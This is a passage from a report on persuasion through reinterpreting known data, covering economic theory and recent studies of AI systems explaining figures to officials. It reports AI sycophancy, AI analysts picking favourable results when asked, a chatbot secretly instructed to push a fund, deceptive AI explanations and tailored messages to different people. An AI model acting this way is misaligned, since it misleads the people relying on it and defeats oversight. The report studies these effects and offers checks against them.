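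Aina compares the theory with surveys from the 2020 US presidential election. Before the election, Donald Trump claimed that the vote might be rigged against him. Democrats were then 11 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be confident that their own vote would be counted accurately. After the result, the gap was 52 points. Republicans were also much less confident in states that Trump narrowly lost than in states he narrowly won. The gap was much wider than after earlier elections, which fits the theory. But supporters of a losing candidate usually lose some confidence in the count, and they may prefer to think they were cheated. The surveys can't separate these causes from the effect of Trump's claim.

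If an adviser speaks before the result is known, an observer can catch him changing his explanation to suit the result by collecting what he and his allies say and checking which explanation they would use for each possible result. The allies' statements matter because members of a party can tell different stories, each consistent on its own. If the adviser waits for the result, he gives only the explanation he needs, and an observer would have to compare what he says across many results.

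### Insisting on one consistent story

A listener might try to protect herself by making the adviser commit to one explanation before the result arrives. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2022) shows that this never benefits the adviser but can hurt the listener. The listener in that paper knows how often each result occurs and accepts any explanation that gets those frequencies right, without comparing how well explanations fit.

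Suppose Pat is this kind of listener and thinks 40% of funds are good. Of 100 funds, 30 good ones and 15 bad ones have a high year, while 10 good ones and 45 bad ones have a low year. On his own, Pat would invest after a high year and stay out after a low one, which is the right decision for 75 of the 100 funds.

The broker wants Pat to invest as often as possible. If he has to choose one explanation in advance, he can't present both results as good news, so he picks the more common one, which is a low year. He says that good funds always have low years, perhaps because they buy shares that haven't recovered yet, and that only 15 of the 60 bad funds do. This gets the frequency of low years right, at 55%. Pat now thinks that a fund with a low year has a 73% chance of being good, and that a fund with a high year is certainly bad, so he usually buys the wrong funds:

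| Arrangement | Funds Pat invests in, out of 100 | Right decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No broker | 45 | 75 |
| Broker commits to one explanation in advance | 55 | 25 |
| Broker commits in advance but knows whether the fund is good | 75 | 45 |
| Broker explains each result after it arrives | 100 | 40 |
| Broker designs the evidence himself | 80 | 60 |

A broker who can wait persuades Pat to buy every fund, so Pat at least gets the good funds that had high years. A broker who knows that a fund is good expects a high year, so he tells the truth about what a high year means. In the last row, the broker designs a test that passes all 40 good funds and 40 of the 60 bad ones. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, he then can't do better than interpreting the results honestly.

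Committing the adviser hurts the listener only when the unfavourable result is more common, the adviser can persuade the listener that it is good news, and the favourable result really is worth acting on. In other cases, it sometimes helps. The third row also depends on Pat being very naive, since anyone who thinks about it can tell from the broker's choice of explanation whether the fund is good.

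Consistency is therefore weak evidence of honesty. An observer should also check whether the explanation treats the most common result as the good news. Ispano notes that a listener who already knows which result is more favourable may reject an explanation that says the opposite.

### Designing the evidence and interpreting it

The prosecutor who designs an investigation but has to interpret the result honestly gets 60 convictions out of 100. If he could also reinterpret the result, and the judge would consider any reading, he could get all 100 with a coin toss. The true reading gives heads a fit of 50%. If the coin lands heads, he claims that it does so for every guilty defendant and for 30% of innocent ones. The judge's prior probability of guilt is 30%, so this reading has a fit of 51%. She accepts it because it fits better than the true one, and concludes that the defendant is 59% likely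 to be guilty. If the coin lands tails, he makes the same claim about tails.

It matters a great deal whether an interpreter can reverse the meaning of a result. In *The Design and Interpretation of Information* (Ichihashi and Meng, 2021), one party designs an experiment and then interprets the result. Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, points out that this interpreter can exaggerate a result or play it down but can't turn good news into bad. Under these rules, interpretation still distorts the listener's decision, but the chance to interpret also encourages the designer to run a more informative experiment. When the second effect is larger, both sides do better than they would if the listener read the evidence correctly.

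News outlets also supply evidence and interpretation together. In the main version of *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, consumers want to feel hopeful about their decisions, and the outlet gives them an "empowering" story in which only their own actions determine outcomes. Its reports always pass on good news and sometimes present bad news as good. Without the story, slanted reports wouldn't make consumers more hopeful than accurate ones, because people who interpret news correctly can plan better with accurate reports.

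The slant and the story can work together. Suppose a sector grows in 50 periods out of 100. An outlet reports growth in all 50 and in 10 of the others, and readers buy whenever it reports growth, so they succeed in 50 of 60 cases. A reader who thinks that only her own decisions matter concludes that buying works 83% of the time, though buying at random would work half the time. If she then buys regardless of what the outlet reports, the record of buyers gets worse, and the outlet in the theory allows for this when it decides how far to slant its reports.

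When consumers' preferences are spread evenly, a single outlet gives nobody any information. It splits them into two camps that always act in opposite ways, one that believes the empowering story and one that believes neither actions nor conditions matter. With many small competing outlets, some consumers get complete information and the true story, while the rest believe that only outside conditions matter.

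An observer can see whether the party that designed a test or selected the reports is also interpreting them. Anyone who knows the test's design can work out that the prosecutor's coin provides no evidence about guilt. When the design is unknown, a long record helps, because an outlet that slants its news errs mostly in one direction.

### An honest researcher against a hostile interpreter

Jain studies the opposite case, in which the party that supplies the evidence is honest and someone else misinterprets it. A voter thinks there is a 40% chance that an immigration policy is good, and she will vote for it if she puts the chance at 50% or more. A researcher wants her to decide well, so he designs a study and reports the result truthfully. A politician who wants her to vote for the policy whether or not it is good then offers his own reading of the result, and she adopts whichever reading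 fits the result better.

Suppose the study always reveals the truth. If the policy is bad, the result is unfavourable, and the researcher's reading of that result has a fit of 60%. The politician replies that good policies always produce this result and two-thirds of bad ones do too. His reading has a fit of 80% and raises the voter's belief that the policy is good to 50%, so she votes for it. She also votes for it after a favourable result, so she is right only 40% of the time. Without the study she would have voted against it and been right 60% of the time.

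The researcher does better with a blunter study, in which bad policies always produce an unfavourable result and good ones do so half the time. An unfavourable result now has a fit of 80% under the true reading (60% + 20%), and no reading that gets the voter to 50% can fit better. The voter therefore votes against the policy after an unfavourable result and for it after a favourable one, and is right 80% of the time. The researcher still describes the study truthfully, but the voter can't tell whether the researcher's or the politician's account is true, so she goes by fit.

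The best study design depends on the voter's prior that the policy is good. At one in three or below, the politician can't overturn an unfavourable result, so the researcher should reveal everything. At 50% or above, no study helps, because the politician can always say that the result was inevitable, which returns the voter to her prior. In between, the study must become less informative as the prior rises. At 45%, good policies must produce an unfavourable result 78% of the time, and the voter is right only 65% of the time.

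The effect of full disclosure also depends on whom the voter trusts. If she adopts the politician's reading only when it fits more than a third better than the researcher's, full disclosure works at a prior of 40%. If she trusts the politician much more than the researcher, he can persuade her even when the study contains no information, and she would be better off without any data.

The case for a blunter study weakens when some readers would ignore the politician, because those readers would be right every time with the full study and only 80% of the time with the blunt one. On these numbers, the full study is better once more than two-thirds of readers would ignore him or her.

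A simpler remedy is to establish beforehand which result counts for the policy and which counts against it. Jain finds that if the voter knows this, full disclosure is best at every prior. An observer can check whether both sides agreed on it before the result came out. If they didn't, the observer can check whether the politician questions the researcher's methods only when the results don't suit him.

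Even when people agree on which way the evidence points, they can exaggerate its strength. In another of Jain's examples, an employee receives feedback that is right 70% of the time, but she doesn't know exactly how reliable it is. She wants to think she is able, so she treats good feedback as 80% reliable and bad feedback as 60% reliable. If she starts out 50% sure of her ability and gets good feedback once and then bad feedback once, the two should cancel out, but she ends up 73% sure.

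### Different explanations for different people

An adviser who speaks to several people at once may have no single explanation that persuades them all. In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, the broker has a second client, Oscar, who thinks 40% of funds are good. Oscar's default explanation is that past returns are unrelated to quality, because 64% of both good and bad funds have a high year. Pat still thinks 20% of funds are good and uses his 75-and-25 rule. The fund has just had a high year, and each client will invest only if he thinks it is more than 50% likely to be good.

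The broker can persuade both Pat and Oscar in private. He tells each that all good funds have high years, but gives them different figures for bad funds. He tells Pat that about 19% of bad funds have high years, which raises Pat's belief to 57%. He tells Oscar that 40% do, which raises Oscar's belief to 62.5%.

Neither figure works on both Pat and Oscar if the broker announces it publicly. If Pat hears 40%, he accepts it, because it makes a high year less surprising than his own explanation did, but his belief reaches only 38%. If Oscar hears 19%, he keeps his own explanation, which has a fit of 64%, because the new one has a fit of only 51%. No other single figure works either, because Pat needs to hear 25% or less and Oscar needs to hear at least 40%. Publishing both explanations also fails, because Pat would adopt the one meant for Oscar.

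A public explanation can even lose the adviser a client. If Pat's prior were 25%, he would reach 50% on his own, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam count as enough to invest. The explanation meant for Oscar would lower Pat's belief to 45%, and Pat would no longer invest.

The problem arises because Oscar and Pat differ in both their priors and their default explanations. Oscar's default fits the data so well that he accepts only a modest claim, while Pat's prior is so low that he needs a bold one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that one public message can persuade two people who are each persuadable in private if they share either a prior or a default explanation.

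An adviser also gains by knowing what each person has already seen. Aina gives the example of a financial adviser whose clients think there is a 30% chance that the market will rise and invest in proportion to that belief. 45% of the clients have a good impression of the market's past and 55% a bad one, but he doesn't know which clients have which impression. His best pair of explanations leads the first group to invest 43% of their money and the second group all of it, an average of 74%. If he knew each client's impression, he could tailor his explanations so that every client invested everything. Knowing would therefore raise the average by 26 percentage points, although the paper gives the gain as 74%.

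An adviser who wants the audience to disagree can sometimes achieve this with one public explanation. In another of Aina's examples, people trust science by default and expect studies of whether smoking causes cancer to be right 99% of the time. A lobby says that scientists look for harm, so 70% of studies would find harm if there were none, and only 50% would if there were some. After a study finds harm, someone who was 70% sure that smoking causes cancer keeps trusting science and becomes almost certain. Someone who was 30% sure adopts the lobby's explanation, and their belief falls to 23%.

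Tailored explanations are hard to detect because each recipient sees only one of them. Pat and Oscar would each get a reasonable letter about the same fund, and neither could tell that the broker had given the other a different figure. Someone who had both letters would see that the figures can't both be right. If an AI system writes to many officials, someone who keeps copies of what it sends can compare them in the same way. Differences in emphasis or detail are normal, since people need to know different things, but different claims about how often the same data would occur are a warning sign.

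## Judging AI-generated explanations given to officials

Economists developed the theory of persuasion by explanation with human advisers in mind. Several of its assumptions change when an official asks an AI system to explain her department's figures, and some of the changes help her.

### What an AI system changes

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener can judge explanations but can't think of any herself. An official with an AI system can ask it for five explanations of the same figures, including some that count against the policy she favours, and compare how well they fit. This removes the listener's main weakness, provided that the official asks and that the system makes the rival explanations as good as it can.

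But the rivals may have more in common than she thinks. In the theory, rival advisers are separate people with separate aims, whereas two answers from one AI system come from the same training. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 AI agents that each analysed the same New York Stock Exchange data and had to choose how to measure market efficiency. All 50 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus chose variance ratios, while 87% of the 100 running on its sister system, Claude Sonnet, chose autocorrelation. If 50 officials had each put the question to Opus, they would all have got the same method, but their agreement would have been no evidence that it was right.

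Private persuasion also takes little work with an AI system. A human adviser who wants to give 200 officials different explanations has to write all 200. Private explanations can persuade people whom no single public explanation could, as the earlier case of Pat and Oscar showed, but until now the labour of writing them has limited how often anyone tried.

In the theory, the adviser speaks once, while an AI system can answer each objection as the official raises it. The theory's adviser also has one aim, which the listener could in principle find out, but it is often unclear whose aim an AI system's explanation serves.

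### Hard to find, easy to check

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asks how much work it takes to find a persuasive message. In his model, an adviser has a set of true facts and can mention any selection of them. The adviser wants to know whether some selection would raise the listener's belief in a claim above a given level. With 30 facts, there are about a billion selections.

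The adviser can't just add the most helpful facts one at a time, because each fact changes what the others mean. "Waiting times fell" is good news about a hospital until the listener hears that it stopped taking new patients. "The hospital lost a tenth of its staff" sounds bad, but next to "it treated as many patients as before" it looks like evidence of good management.

Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one that works in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. He thinks this helps explain why law and politics need so much skilled labour, and why people accept explanations they could in principle have worked out for themselves.

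His printed proof has a gap. It starts from a puzzle that computer scientists know to be hard, in which the solver must choose groups of items so that every item appears exactly once. He turns each group into a fact and claims that the adviser succeeds exactly when the puzzle has a solution. But with the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, an adviser who mentions all three facts succeeds, because every item is in some group and no item is in all of them. The puzzle has no solution in this case, since any two groups overlap and no single group contains every item.

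The conclusion still holds, because it can be proved using a different problem. Suppose each fact answers some of the listener's doubts but also slightly weakens the adviser's case. If a single unanswered doubt would make him fail to persuade the listener, he has to answer them all using no more than a certain number of facts. This is the "set cover" problem, which is also NP-complete.

Wojtowicz treats choosing an explanation as the same problem as choosing facts. But if the listener will consider any explanation, the adviser doesn't need to search, because the relationship between how well an explanation fits the data and how far it moves the listener's beliefs gives him the best one directly. Finding the best explanation becomes difficult when he has to build it from existing pieces, such as the variables in a database.

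Even then, the result describes the worst case. Wojtowicz mentions an easy case, in which each fact is a random draw from a bell curve and the adviser wants the average to look high. He can do this by mentioning only the high draws. The database search that put coal between cities and liver cancer was easy too. With 500 variables, an adviser who wants to put one variable between two others has 498 candidates. If he wants two in a row, he has about 250,000, which an ordinary computer can also check quickly. An AI system probably adds the next step, picking the candidates that would make a believable story and writing it, which used to take up a person's time.

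An official can quickly check that an explanation supports a claim, but this protects her less than it seems to, because that support is also what persuades her. To learn whether another explanation would support the opposite claim equally well, somebody has to search for one. Easy search is therefore most useful to an official who uses it to challenge the explanation she already likes.

### Where the bias comes from

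An AI system's explanation can lean towards a conclusion because somebody told the system to favour it. The *operator*, the company or agency that sets the system up, can write instructions that the official never sees.

An AI-generated explanation can also be biased because training has made the system too eager to agree with its users. Developers train these systems partly on the scores that people give to their answers. Allen and Peterson (2026) point out in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that if people sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations, this training rewards agreement. Stanford University (2026) reports on a study in *Science* which found that AI systems are far more agreeable than people when giving advice on personal matters, even about harmful or illegal behaviour. Users of the agreeable systems became more convinced that they were right, and they still preferred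 those systems. The study concerned personal quarrels rather than data, but it suggests that users won't push developers to fix the problem.

The remaining possibility is that the system has aims of its own, which neither the operator nor the official gave it. None of the experiments described below isolates this. The nearest evidence is about how training can instil a habit of persuading. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small AI system with a reward that rose when its listener moved towards a target position. It became about as persuasive as much larger systems, and the improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained with. The researchers chose the target, so the aim wasn't the system's own. The listeners were also AI systems, and the experiment tested the choice of which information to reveal, not the reinterpretation of known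 data.

These sources leave different traces across a group of officials:

| Source of the lean | Conclusion that the explanations favour |
|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The one the operator wants, for every official |
| Tendency to please | The one each official seems to want, so officials who disagree get opposite explanations |
| The system's own aims | One that nobody asked for, for every official |
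| Habits of method | Whatever the usual method gives, often for every official |

It is hard to tell from a single decision whether an AI has an aim or a habit. The difference should show over many decisions, because an AI with an aim would favour the same outcome even when that requires a different method each time. The Opus agents' preference for variance ratios looks like a habit, since it had no obvious connection to any outcome.

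### Why agreeing with the official is easiest

The trade-off between fit and movement implies that agreeable explanations are easy to believe, which makes the tendency to please matter more. This is an inference from Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, and the experiments below don't test it.

Suppose an official is 80% sure that a programme works. The best possible fit of an explanation is 1 ÷ movement, so it depends on where the explanation leaves her:

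| Her belief that the programme works, afterwards | Movement | Best possible fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 80% |
| 90% | 1.13 | 89% |
| 80% (unchanged) | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 20% | 4 | 25% |

An explanation that makes her certain she was right can fit twice as well as the best explanation that leaves her undecided.

Now suppose the programme's first-year results are poor. She would ordinarily expect poor results from 20% of programmes that work and 80% of those that don't. This default has a fit of 32% (16% + 16%), and an honest reading would leave her 50% sure that the programme works. But an AI system can offer the explanation that first-year results are always poor because new programmes take time to settle in. Its fit is 100%, and she goes back to 80%. A critic who wants her to give up on the programme can't move her as far, because by the earlier limit, no explanation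 of these results can make her more than 62.5% (20 ÷ 32) sure that it has failed.

A system that gives each official an explanation he will accept can also lead colleagues to opposite conclusions. Suppose a colleague with the same default explanation thinks the programme has a 30% chance of working. The same poor results should lower his estimate to about 10%. If both officials will consider any explanation, the system could tell the first that good programmes always start badly and bad ones never do, and tell the second that bad programmes always start badly and good ones never do. The fit would be 80% for the first official and 70% for the second, compared with 32% and 62% under the default explanation, so both would accept. The first would become certain that the programme works and the second that it doesn't. These two explanations are too extreme for most real listeners, but milder versions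 would also push the officials' beliefs apart.

The inference depends on the listener judging explanations by how well they fit the known data, which many of Aina and Schneider's participants didn't do. An official who remembers several successful programmes that started well could also refute the claim that all successful programmes start badly.

### One dataset, many AI analysts

An official may ask an AI system both to produce a department's figures from raw data and to explain them. In several experiments, researchers gave many AI agents the same data and question and changed only the instructions. These experiments are close to this report's subject because the conclusions change while the data stay the same. But they test only what AI systems write, not whether anyone believes it.

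Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. The question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Most of the human teams had concluded that the data don't support this. The researchers ran two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each under three sets of instructions, and counted how many runs concluded that the data support the hypothesis:

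| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| "You believe" immigration reduces support | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the defensible results that best match the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made little difference, and the changes in that row are small enough to be chance. The instruction to select favourable results raised Claude Code's support from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. On average, 19% of the estimates in a neutral run were statistically significant in the hypothesised direction, compared with 26% in a run with that instruction, and the margins of error overlap.

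The change came mainly from how the agent got from estimates to a verdict. In 10 of the 20 neutral runs, Claude Code's conclusion quoted a rule it had written in advance, such as requiring at least four of six results to be significant. Only 2 of the 20 selective runs did this. Twelve of the selective runs never stated a rule, and at least ten of those ended in support. One run argued for support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the right direction, but the estimates came from overlapping data, so they would tend to fall on the same side even if the true effect were zero.

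An official who checked the numbers in such a report would find nothing wrong with them, so she would have to ask what result would have counted as a failure and whether the analyst had decided that before seeing the estimates. Codex's behaviour shows that the problem varies between AI systems. Human analysts can have it too. Among the 73 teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

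Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger version, with 4,946 analyses by four AI systems. They used three datasets: one on red cards in football, one on television news and political views, and one on how long programmers take with AI help. The instructions given to the AI systems ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for supportive results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two extremes by 34 percentage points for the television data and 66 for the programming data. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

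Bertran and colleagues also had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit every analysis with access to the full record of the work. It rejected about a third of them, but more than half of those in which the analyst had looked for support. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between results under different instructions but did not close it. So a competent reviewer who reads one analysis at a time can pass sound-looking work that the analyst chose for its conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts, and its work had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. It may have done better work, or the auditor may have been lenient towards a style like its own.

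In both of these experiments, a belief or expectation changed the verdicts much less than an order to find support. Allen and Peterson studied something in between, a hint about which result somebody would welcome. They made up price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger, so they knew the true effect of merging. They gave the data to 14 AI systems, sometimes with neutral framing and sometimes with a hint at a preferred result. The systems that were most often right under neutral framing were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most under the hint.

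Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable AI systems tend to be more easily swayed by hints because they see more defensible ways to analyse the data and read more into how someone asks a question. They also considered the opposite possibility, that capable systems would recognise a hint as irrelevant and ignore it, but their results mostly go against this. If they are right, an official who picks the AI system with the best test scores may be choosing one that is more likely to give her the answer she seems to want.

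Conclusions can also vary when nobody pushes for a particular result. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that AI data analyses differ between runs with identical settings, and recommends running each task many times, with systems from at least two providers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, AI agents were asked whether trading volume was growing. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be true if the average share price rose. A single such choice explained up to 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates, depending on the question.

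That kind of disagreement can be useful to an official, because it shows her which choice the answer depends on. It becomes dangerous when she sees only one answer. Without inventing anything, someone who wants to say that trading is booming can keep asking an AI system for analyses until one counts dollars, and then pass on only that one.

### What AI explanations do to people

The best evidence on whether people follow AI advice about facts in front of them comes from *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). In this study, online investors chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. Each investor had already decided how much to invest per period, and that amount determined which fund was better, whatever the market did.

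Someone investing 100 units can see this by subtracting the fees. The first fund leaves 98 × 91%, or 89.2, to grow with the index, and the second leaves 94 × 97%, or 91.2. For someone investing 45 units, the first fund is better because it leaves 39.1, while the second leaves 37.8. The second fund becomes better above about 67 units.

Some investors could exchange up to ten messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, and didn't tell the investors. In another version, the investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. Others chatted with a person who earned a commission for selling a particular fund. The table shows how many investors picked the better fund:

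| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Person on commission | 80% | 49% |

Without any advice, 64% picked the better fund. So the same chatbot could prevent most mistakes or nearly double them, depending on an instruction investors couldn't see. If it promoted each fund equally often, investors would do about as well as with no advice.

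Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. They didn't learn which choice would trigger the bonus, so even a suspicious investor couldn't tell in which direction to adjust. Disclosure did little in Barron and Fries's investment game either. Greubel and colleagues also cite research by Salvi and colleagues in which labelling products as sponsored didn't make a chatbot that promoted them significantly less persuasive.

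The experiment is close to a test of reinterpretation, since the investors knew the fees and the amount and could work out the right answer by arithmetic. But it had no version in which the chatbot gave only a recommendation, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the explanation and how much from investors following a confident adviser. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the chatbot's advantage over people to more persuasive arguments, based on scores from GPT-5 mini. The same system wrote the chatbot's half of the conversations, so the scores may partly reflect a bias toward its own style. A small extra group of professional financial advisers did better than the lay people but worse than the chatbot.

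Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of an explanation separately from that of the recommendation. Their 320 participants each saw tables of facts about people. Some judged whether a student had passed a course, using facts such as absences and study time, while others judged from census data whether someone earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each of 20 judgments, participants learned whether they had been right.

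The explanations didn't make people more accurate. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, and probably also with a mildly persuasive one. The extremely persuasive explanations had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants found them overdone. Marusich and colleagues then ran an unplanned analysis of the cases in which the prediction was wrong. People with only the prediction followed it less often when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

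The experiment could have missed a small gain. When a system is right 70% of the time, an explanation that makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, raises their accuracy by only 2 points. That is hard to detect with 80 people per type of explanation. But explanations that help people judge should also help them spot the system's mistakes, and the ones tested didn't.

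This tests explanations for data that people can see, but the explanations were honest in that they supported what the system had actually predicted. Danry and colleagues studied dishonest ones in 2025, and according to the title of their paper, deceptive explanations by AI systems change people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones do. Their study concerns whether a claim is true, so it tests persuasion in general. A deceptive explanation can also introduce false facts, which the advisers in this report's theory never do.

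The strongest results on persuasive power are also about persuasion in general. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In a debate or an appeal for money, the persuader can bring new facts, so these results don't show how persuasive AI systems are when they can use only facts the listener already has.

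### From online participants to officials

Greubel and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both recruited participants through Prolific rather than recruiting officials. Their participants had no reason to care in advance which fund was better or whether a given student had passed. An official with data from her own department differs from these participants in ways that probably have opposing effects.

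An official can check an explanation against what she already knows. She has seen other programmes begin, may remember why last year's figures jumped, and can ask the person who collected them. Participants in the experiments mostly lacked this protection.

But an official's questions seldom have answers she can check. An investor with a calculator could have caught the Bayreuth chatbot, and Marusich's participants found out after each judgment whether they had been right. An official who accepts the explanation that new programmes always start badly may wait years to find out whether it is right, and by then other things will have changed too.

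The official also usually has a view before she asks, and people around her know it. The experiments with AI analysts suggest that telling the AI system she supports the programme will have little effect by itself. But if a member of her staff asks for the best evidence in its favour, that is the kind of instruction that took Claude Code from 10% support to 90%. If the staff member passes on only the conclusion, the official won't know that anyone asked for favourable evidence.

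## Testing an explanation before acting on it

Someone who has to act on an explanation can first run eight checks on it, ordered roughly from least to most effort. None can prove the explanation true, but any of them can give her a reason to stop.

### Before hearing the explanation

The first step is to write down the prior and the default explanation. The later calculations depend on both, and a listener who has already heard a good story will struggle to remember what she would have thought without it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest sources for both to economists applying their theory, and a listener can use the same ones. The prior can come from similar cases, such as the price histories of many shares when the question is about one. The default can come from a standard account of the subject, such as the view that share prices move like coin tosses.

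This takes minutes if somebody has already counted similar cases and much longer if nobody has. It does little by itself. When Barron and Fries asked investors for their own explanation before they heard the adviser's, the investors' estimates got no more accurate.

### Using only the data already known

*2. Calculating the limit.* Divide the listener's prior by the probability that her default explanation gives the data. If the result is below the probability at which she would act, no explanation of these data should change her decision. The calculation is quick, but it does not protect her when the data are surprising under her default, as the entrepreneur's record was.

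*3. Ask which results the explanation rules out.* The listener can ask the adviser what result would have counted against his explanation. If, like the politician in Aina's election example, he would have had an explanation ready for any result, he has given her no reason to believe this one.

The question works best on the stories that fit best, because they have to include the claim that something always happens. If the story is that the best founders always start with two failures and three successes, one outstanding founder who started differently refutes it. The milder story that something changed after the second failure rules out neither success nor failure for the sixth company, so the investor can test it only by recording predictions based on it and checking how often they come true.

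Asking the adviser is easy, but checking the answer requires other cases in which the truth is known. The adviser can also avoid being proved wrong by adding exceptions later, so the listener should get the answer in writing.

*4. Count the stories he could have told.* The entrepreneur's investor can allow for the adviser's choice among four possible changes by giving every story a starting weight, multiplying each weight by the story's fit, and averaging the forecasts:

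| Story | Fit | Forecast | Final weight if all five start equal | Final weight if "no change" starts with half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1/60 | 57% | 10% | 30% |
| Change after the first company | 1/40 | 67% | 15% | 11% |
| Change after the second | 1/12 | 80% | 49% | 38% |
| Change after the third | 1/36 | 75% | 16% | 13% |
| Change after the fourth | 1/60 | 67% | 10% | 8% |
| Average forecast | | | 74% | 70% |

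Equal starting weights favour the adviser because a change has four versions, which together start out four times as likely as no change. If the investor thinks a change is as likely as not, "no change" should start with half the weight, and her forecast is 70%. The adviser's chosen story fits five times better than the default, but his four stories fit only 2.3 times better on average.

Another way to allow for the adviser's choice of story is to ask how often he would have found one if nothing had changed. Suppose each founder has the same chance of success with every company, and all success rates are equally common among founders. For about 37% of founders with five companies, the adviser could still find a story of change that fits at least as well as the truth and raises the forecast. He could find one that fits five times better for only about 3% of them, so allowing for his choice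 weakens his case but doesn't destroy it.

The arithmetic is easy with four stories but harder when an analyst could have made hundreds of choices about which records to include and what to adjust for. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) proposes using AI agents to do the counting. Many agents analyse the same data, and a log records every analysis they try. The *m-value* is the probability that an analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. The paper applies this method to results from human teams who had studied immigration and support for welfare. If those teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have been in the most extreme 5% of the range, but 13.5% were.

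Each agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a hundred analyses would cost less than $200. But the agents may share habits, and if they all avoid a reasonable method, a result from that method will look more extreme than it is.

### Using new facts

*5. One test is to look for data that allow only one reading.* The adviser can't explain such data away. He and the listener should agree on what each possible result would mean before they look. The search takes effort and can backfire if it turns up more data that are open to interpretation.

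*6. Common causes the adviser left out.* Unlike the listeners in Burkovskaya and Starkov's theory, a real listener can ask what else might affect both the supposed cause and the outcome, then check whether the two are still linked among cases that are alike in that respect. If the adviser has presented a chain of causes, the listener should first look up how the first cause and the final outcome relate directly.

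This takes knowledge of the subject and data on each cause she names. She may miss one and so accept a false link. She can also go wrong by naming a cause without checking it, since people can defend almost any belief by citing hidden causes.

*7. Score the explanation only on later data.* Suppose the entrepreneur's sixth company fails. The chance of this was 20% under the story that something changed after the second company and 43% under the default, so the default predicted the new result better. If the investor scored both on all six companies, the story of a change would still lead, with a fit of 1/60 against 1/140, because it would be credited for fitting the first five results, which the adviser had seen when he chose it. Scored this way, it would still lead after three new failures in a row, tie after four and fall behind only after five.

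Schwartzstein and Sunderam did a similar test on *Good to Great*. They compared two explanations of the 11 chosen firms' share returns, that their average return was constant and that it changed when Collins said the firms became great. Over his 30 years of data, the returns were more than eight times as probable with a change as without one. When they added the next 20 years, the returns were 23% less probable with a change than without one. The firms had returned about 6% a year before the supposed change and 23% a year in the 15 years after it, but they returned about 5% a year in the added years.

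Testing an explanation delays the decision, and one new result proves little. If the sixth company had succeeded, the story of a change would have predicted that result better (80% against 57%). The adviser can also revise his story when the new data arrive. Collins later argued that the reasons for a winning streak remain valid even if the company can't keep it up, and he wrote another book, *How the Mighty Fall*. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that *Good to Great* was still among the five best-selling business books in 2016–2017.

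*8. Look for evidence from interventions.* Assigning the supposed cause by lottery is the strongest check on a causal claim, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the common causes. It is also usually the most expensive check, and often impossible. For example, nobody can use a lottery to decide which founders learn from their failures. A trial can also miss a small effect, and its result may hold only where it took place.

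### Does it help to be warier?

In theory, a listener who wants to avoid all this work will often do better by being harder to persuade, but will sometimes do worse.

*Discounting explanations from interested advisers.* Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a listener who applies a fixed percentage cut to the fit of any explanation that serves the adviser. The limit on her belief falls by the same percentage. A cut of slightly more than 12.5% would keep Pat from investing, because it lowers his limit from 57% to below the 50% at which he would invest. The entrepreneur's investor would need a cut of more than 80% to reject the story that something changed, because that story fits five times as well as her default.

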